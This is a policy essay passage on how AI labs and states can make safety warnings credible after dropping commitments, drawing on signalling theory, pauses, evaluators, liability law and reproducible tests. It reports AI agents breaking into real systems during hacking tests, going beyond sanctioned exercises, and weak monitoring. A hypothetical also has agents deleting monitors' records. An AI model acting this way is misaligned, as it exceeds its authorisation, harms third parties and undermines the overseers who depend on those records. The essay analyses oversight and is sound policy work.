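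Kraus infers that foreign leaders trying to ease tensions with Trump may hesitate to push for AI policies he dislikes. Some evidence supports this. At their 2025 summit in Canada, the G7's leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not include the word "safety", although the group had written a code of conduct about AI's risks two years earlier. NATO, which had promised in 2024 to promote responsible use of AI, published a plan in 2025 to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that this would involve some risk.

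Allied leaders may also have wanted these changes themselves. France turned towards lighter rules a year before Trump won the election. When Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris, it complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but Britain's stated objection differed from that of Vance, who objected to too much caution. An observer can't conclude that one government was following the other just because both refused to sign the same text.

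Mercer's theory predicts that an ally that wanted the US to keep its safety rules would blame American character for dropping them. It would attribute the return to testing in 2026 to circumstances, such as the Mythos scare, and so would not trust the US much more afterwards. An ally that was glad to see the rules go would attribute the American retreat to circumstances, such as Chinese competition, and think no worse of the US. A European official who had spent years negotiating the AI Act is more likely to fit the first description, and a French minister worried about Mistral is more likely to fit the second. Testing this would require the private opinions of both kinds of official, which allies have not published.

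The theory is harder to apply to China because it isn't clear whether Beijing disliked the American retreat. A less careful rival may build dangerous models sooner, but it also makes China look responsible by comparison. Zhong did blame the attack on a lasting feature of American policy, its faith in the market, and Mercer expects people to explain conduct they dislike in this way.

Some governments have widened their options beyond the US. Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in 2025, and its safety institute signed a memorandum with Canada's. Singapore, which works closely with the US on security, was considering an invitation to join a Chinese-led AI body in September 2026, according to another headline in The Straits Times. Zhou reports that European countries have adopted open models, including Chinese ones, to depend less on any single American supplier. A government that doubted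 the US would do these things, but governments also talk to China because it makes advanced AI, and buy open models because they are cheap. Zhou's claim is also about the supply of AI, not its safety.

An ally's silence is also weak evidence of whether it trusts the US. A country that relies on American troops for its defence has strong reasons not to call Washington unreliable in public, particularly on a subject where that country has loosened its own rules. If a British minister would keep quiet whether or not she trusted the US, outsiders can't infer her view from her silence.

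Allies may also have learned little from Trump's reversal of Biden's executive order because they already expected it. During his first term, Trump left or moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal, the Open Skies Treaty and the World Health Organization. The order's end should have lowered allies' trust in American AI commitments only slightly, since most of the damage to American credibility predated those commitments.

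If states have separate reputations for different things, allies could go on believing American warnings. A government may expect the next president to abandon any AI agreement and still believe a test result from American scientists, particularly if its own institute can repeat the test, as Britain's can for some models. Allies without such an institute must rely more on what the US tells them, and they would have the most trouble if American officials began to describe the same results differently after each election.

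## What can make a warning credible after a retreat

An ally that can't test a model itself needs some other reason to believe a speaker that has broken a commitment. Repeating the warning in stronger language doesn't provide one, because an insincere speaker can do the same. Political scientists first studied this problem in the context of threats, and much of their work builds on a paper by James Fearon.

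### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to back up their words. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, typically by making a promise in front of voters who would punish them for breaking it. They can also sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover whatever happens next, as a government does when it mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

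*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to Schelling, who proposed it when the United States needed others to believe its threats to fight around the world.

Fearon acknowledged that the logic that prevents bluffing in his model doesn't always work in practice. One reason may be that real signals have side benefits. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible again in his model, which includes both effects.

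Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two differences allow four combinations. The other two are what he called instalment costs, such as the expense of running a foreign base year after year, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now but can offset by following through. Packing is a reducible cost for someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel. Packed bags make the threat more believable because the packing is wasted only if the person stays.

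Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | None | Building test facilities |
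| Instalment | Later, often in stages | None | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. A high cost made the threat more credible for all four kinds, but a low cost helped only if X could recover it by carrying out the threat. If people judge companies the same way, most small sacrifices will do little for a company's credibility.

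These signals have to be adapted for warnings, where the listener wants to know what the speaker believes. Let v be what a company gains if people believe its warning, c the cost of some precaution, and s the value of the extra safety to a company that thinks the danger is real. An insincere company takes the precaution only if v is greater than c. A sincere one takes it if v + s is greater than c. The precaution therefore distinguishes between them only if

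v < c < v + s

A precaution reveals little about a company's sincerity if it requires so little sacrifice that sincere and insincere companies both take it, or so much that neither does. It also reveals little if it benefits the company in some other way, because an insincere company then has a reason to take it too.

A retreat does most damage to the first kind of signal, tying hands. Anthropic made a public promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Critics complained, but within nine months the company had sold shares to the public. Both Anthropic and its audience now know that it can withstand the penalty for dropping a promise, so another promise backed only by its reputation should persuade people less. Money or time that a company has already given up doesn't have this weakness. Leaders in Fearon's model did better by tying their hands, but a company that has already dropped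 one promise may do better by sinking costs.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI gave up some training time in August 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that for two weeks the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good answers. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "critical" threshold for hacking in its safety policy.

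OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Unlike the two-week pause, which was a sunk cost, the monitoring is an instalment cost that OpenAI has to keep paying.

OpenAI paused training at an awkward time. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘晓洁, 2026), or "Slamming on the Brakes", Liu Xiaojie of the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that investors were disappointed because the company's second-quarter revenue had grown by only 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. A company under that pressure has more to lose by stopping, which may make the pause more believable. But Liu also quotes internet users who wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety whenever a training run went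 badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was for safety or because of a failed run.

Even if the pause was genuine, it was limited evidence of what OpenAI believed. Its agents had just broken into another company's servers, and managers who dismissed the risk of human extinction would still have wanted to prevent another break-in. The pause lends credibility to OpenAI's warnings about agents that hack, but little to its warnings about anything worse.

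In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

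Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The effect on the danger looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reports the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate excludes the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept up that wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks in the group's model, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

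A signal's value depends on how much the company gives up, but the estimate measures only how much time the world gains. A company that launches a model six weeks late could lose customers to a competitor even if the delay sets the technology as a whole back by only a weekend. Still, the small effect is a reason to doubt that Anthropic gave up much, because its other research continued and may let it catch up quickly.

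Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it. Waiting 14 days after each generation would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants Anthropic to stop the car.

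His criticism is mainly about whether the wait protects anyone. He may be right about that, but the wait could still reveal something about Anthropic. Lifland sees some value in the wait as practice. On that view, it is partly a reducible cost, because a company that has learned to work around a 14-day wait will find a 60-day wait easier. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only type that made a threat more credible when the cost was small.

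In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic's history of giving up revenue and part of its lead vindicates its strategy. He argues in part that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes force the company's decisions. In those cases, its sacrifices aren't evidence of what it believes.

That could be true of the six-week delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computers for the next stage of their training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, noted that OpenAI had been slowed by about the same amount that autumn, so Anthropic would have given up less by waiting. A company that cared only about profit would also want better protection for the weights, because they are its most valuable property and could be stolen.

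RogerDearnaley nevertheless considered the delay part of a sincere effort, and pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The move may be the better signal if it lasts, because Anthropic loses their capabilities work for as long as they are away, and former colleagues would notice if they quietly went back. The delay and the move are a reason to think Anthropic's leaders believe their models need tighter control. Both steps are much too small to show that the leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, and an observer who doubted that in October has little reason to change their mind now.

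### Evaluators inside the company

Someone with inside access to Anthropic would know whether its computers were idle in December, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. These evaluators don't have to trust the company's account of its own tests, and people who distrust the company may trust them. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. The White House accord called for something similar across the industry.

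METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much outside reviewers' conclusions can depend on what a company lets them see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the company's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

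Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methods in response to the company's comments. A veto makes a favourable review less convincing, since readers can't know how many unfavourable ones the company has suppressed. But this review was quite critical, so the veto doesn't weaken it.

The terms were better by November. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic shared the full report and extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

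Preparing to share information with an outsider can also lead a company to check its own conduct more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 records of the models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

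Karpf objects that evaluators inside a company may be captured, meaning they come to serve the company they are supposed to check. They may depend on its goodwill for access, or hope to work there, and they spend their days with its staff. Financial auditing has the same weakness. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and approved accounts that turned out to hide enormous debts.

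METR's reviews are some evidence against capture, since both included findings that were presumably unwelcome to Anthropic. But they come from the start of the relationship, when an evaluator has the most reason to prove its independence. The risk of capture is greater after several years, particularly if the company can replace an evaluator it finds difficult. Amodei has proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, should also have to test the most capable models. Evaluators chosen and paid by the government would have less to fear from displeasing the company, though they might face similar pressure from the government.

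### Penalties for false statements

A law can hold a company to a commitment that the company can't drop on its own. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

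California's ban covers false alarms as well as false reassurances, so a company that invented a danger to impress investors would be breaking the law. This makes companies' warnings a little more believable.

However, the law would not have prevented Anthropic's retreat in February. It penalizes a developer for breaking a commitment that is still in force, but lets the developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

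The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Liu reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was over $11.5 billion, or more than $1 million every twelve minutes. The investigation is a more serious threat, because a state that sues can demand internal messages. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The investigation and these protections make it more likely that someone will expose a lie, which in Sartori's model can deter lying even when the formal punishment is small.

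State attorneys general can also use ordinary consumer protection law. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, accusing it of deceptive practices over the safety of a product that children used. Such a case is easier to argue than one about a forecast of catastrophe, because a court can compare what a company told parents with what its chatbots did. A company that wrongly predicts disaster can say it sincerely expected one. California's law explicitly allows this defence by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

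Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. He is clearly right about the largest dangers, since a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that has destroyed the courts. Congress can also override state laws. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and a company that lobbied against that freedom would be working to weaken the rules that constrain it.

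### Conditions stated in advance

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop on its own, and later decided that doing so would be a mistake. It could have avoided part of this problem by saying from the beginning what its rivals would have to do. A sincere company would rarely break a promise such as "we will wait 60 days if our two main competitors do", because keeping it wouldn't require a great sacrifice. If the competitors waited and the company didn't, it couldn't use them as an excuse, and observers could conclude that its promise was probably insincere.

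Conditional promises can also solve the problem of who goes first. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote for president, but only once states with a majority of all electoral votes have joined. Until then, a state that signs gives up nothing. Three AI companies could publish matching conditional promises.

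Amodei's proposals come close to this. He wants the law to make every leading company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic waits 14 days regardless of what anyone else does. Häggström objects that the longer wait depends on what competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. His principle is attractive if one company's delay would delay the outcome, but Anthropic disputes that it would.

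Many of the conditions companies have stated are too vague to test. Examples include Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever lost faith in building AI safely, and Sam Altman's statement in August that OpenAI would act if it felt that capabilities were moving faster than safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to a measurable condition. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports him saying that laboratories might need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. A company could make that condition testable by planting examples of bad behaviour, publishing how many its monitors miss, and promising to stop training if that number exceeds a set limit.

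A good condition can be observed by outsiders and has a realistic chance of being met. One condition in Anthropic's current policy, that every relevant competitor must have strong safeguards, does poorly on both counts. Lifland's group prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. One advantage is that computing power is easier to measure than risk. A company could also set a deadline, for example by promising to publish a stricter policy within 30 days of a rival doing so. Outsiders could soon tell whether it had kept that promise.

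### Evidence that others can reproduce

All these methods help people decide whether to believe the speaker. Sometimes the speaker can instead let them see the danger for themselves, and then its broken promises hardly matter.

The British AI Security Institute provided an example in August 2026. It had given the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this first, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October together with an independent report. According to Liu, the institute also observed unauthorised actions by OpenAI's latest model.

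Anthropic could hardly have staged this for publicity, because a government body ran the test and announced the result. Even someone who thought the company had lied about everything since 2023 would still have to explain the nine attempts. The test was limited, though, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models it releases generally. The result therefore shows what the model might do without those safeguards, which matters a great deal if someone steals the model but less to an ordinary customer.

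Some evidence is also too dangerous to share. Instructions for repeating an attack on a power station would prove that a model could carry it out, but they would also help anyone who wanted to attack one. Imbrie and colleagues recognise this conflict between disclosing enough to send a signal and protecting security. A company can sometimes avoid it by showing the evidence only to a trusted institute, or by publishing a harmless version of the test. The first option still requires people to trust someone, in this case the institute.

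Forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can reproduce something that hasn't happened. A company that expects AI agents to overwhelm the internet within a year can share measurements of what agents do now and how quickly they have improved, along with the calculation behind its forecast. Others can then check the measurements and argue about the calculation. They might reasonably accept every number and still expect progress to slow.

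### What a rival state could use

Most of this works better between parties that already trust each other. A Chinese official who reads about a six-week delay in San Francisco can't visit the data centre to check, and the commenters Liu quotes described OpenAI's safety checks as close to a black box. A short delay also looks like the ordinary gap between two models. A year without a new model would be much harder to fake, because competitors would overtake the company and everyone would notice. The kind of pause Lifland wants could therefore make a warning credible to Chinese officials in a way that Anthropic's delay could not.

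A rival may also see a precaution as preparation for winning. Anthropic is using its delay partly to protect its model weights from theft, including by Chinese intelligence. The delay is like Slantchev's mobilisation because it requires a sacrifice but also strengthens the side that makes it.

Embedded evaluators would not do much to make warnings credible between the United States and China. Beijing has no reason to trust an American organisation that works inside an American company, and Washington is unlikely to let a Chinese organisation do the same work. Lawsuits are slightly more useful because court records can reveal what managers said to each other, and anyone can read the parts that stay public. But the most important evidence about a powerful model is also the most likely to be kept secret for national security reasons.

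Of the examples Imbrie and colleagues give, tracking how data centres use their chips looks the most promising between rivals. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company had stopped a large training run without seeing the model itself, but each government would worry that the inspectors were learning how much computing power it had and where. Conditional promises face the same difficulty, because China can't respond to American restraint that it can't see.

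A warning requires much less trust when it comes with a test that others can run. If an American laboratory publishes a harmless test that makes its own agents misbehave, a Chinese laboratory can run it in-house on Chinese models without telling anyone the result. China has an advantage when it gives the warning, because several Chinese companies release their models' weights. American researchers can examine those models themselves, whatever they think of the Chinese government.

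### One warning in three forms

Suppose an American laboratory that dropped a safety pledge two years ago announces that a popular training method teaches AI agents to delete the records that human monitors rely on. An allied government and a rival government both hear the announcement. Each had thought there was a 20 percent chance of such a problem.

In the first version, the laboratory's chief executive only says so in an essay. In the second, the laboratory also stops training its next model for three months and lets the ally's officials confirm that the computers are idle. In the third, the laboratory keeps training but publishes a test that any government can run on its own models, and both governments run it and find the problem. The figures below are invented. Each pair gives the chance that a government would see that version's evidence if the danger were real, then the chance if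 it were not.

| Form of the warning | Ally: if real / if not | Ally's belief afterwards | Rival: if real / if not | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 90% / 60% | 27% | 90% / 80% | 22% |
| Statement and a three-month halt | 50% / 10% | 56% | 60% / 40% | 27% |
| Statement and a test that finds the problem | 90% / 2% | 92% | 90% / 2% | 92% |

The ally should treat the essay as a reason to ask questions. It can request the laboratory's data and tell its agencies to keep a second copy of their records, which is easy enough to be worthwhile at 27 percent. The rival has more reason to suspect that the essay is a trick to slow it down, so it barely changes its mind. It should still copy its records, since doing so is just as easy for the rival.

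The halt gives the two governments different evidence. The ally has seen the idle computers and can be fairly sure that the laboratory is worried. The laboratory could still be wrong, so the ally should now pay for proper tests before it uses any agents trained this way. The rival knows only that the laboratory says it has stopped, and it might even train faster to catch up during the three months.

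The test makes the laboratory's history irrelevant to both governments. The laboratory also took a risk by publishing the test, because if it had found nothing, belief in the danger would have fallen below 3 percent. Both governments should repeat the test on other models and stop using the training method until someone fixes it. If the laboratory then proposes that everyone halt training for a year, the ally can ask for inspectors and consider joining. The rival should repair its own agents and refuse to halt until it can check whether the Americans have stopped.
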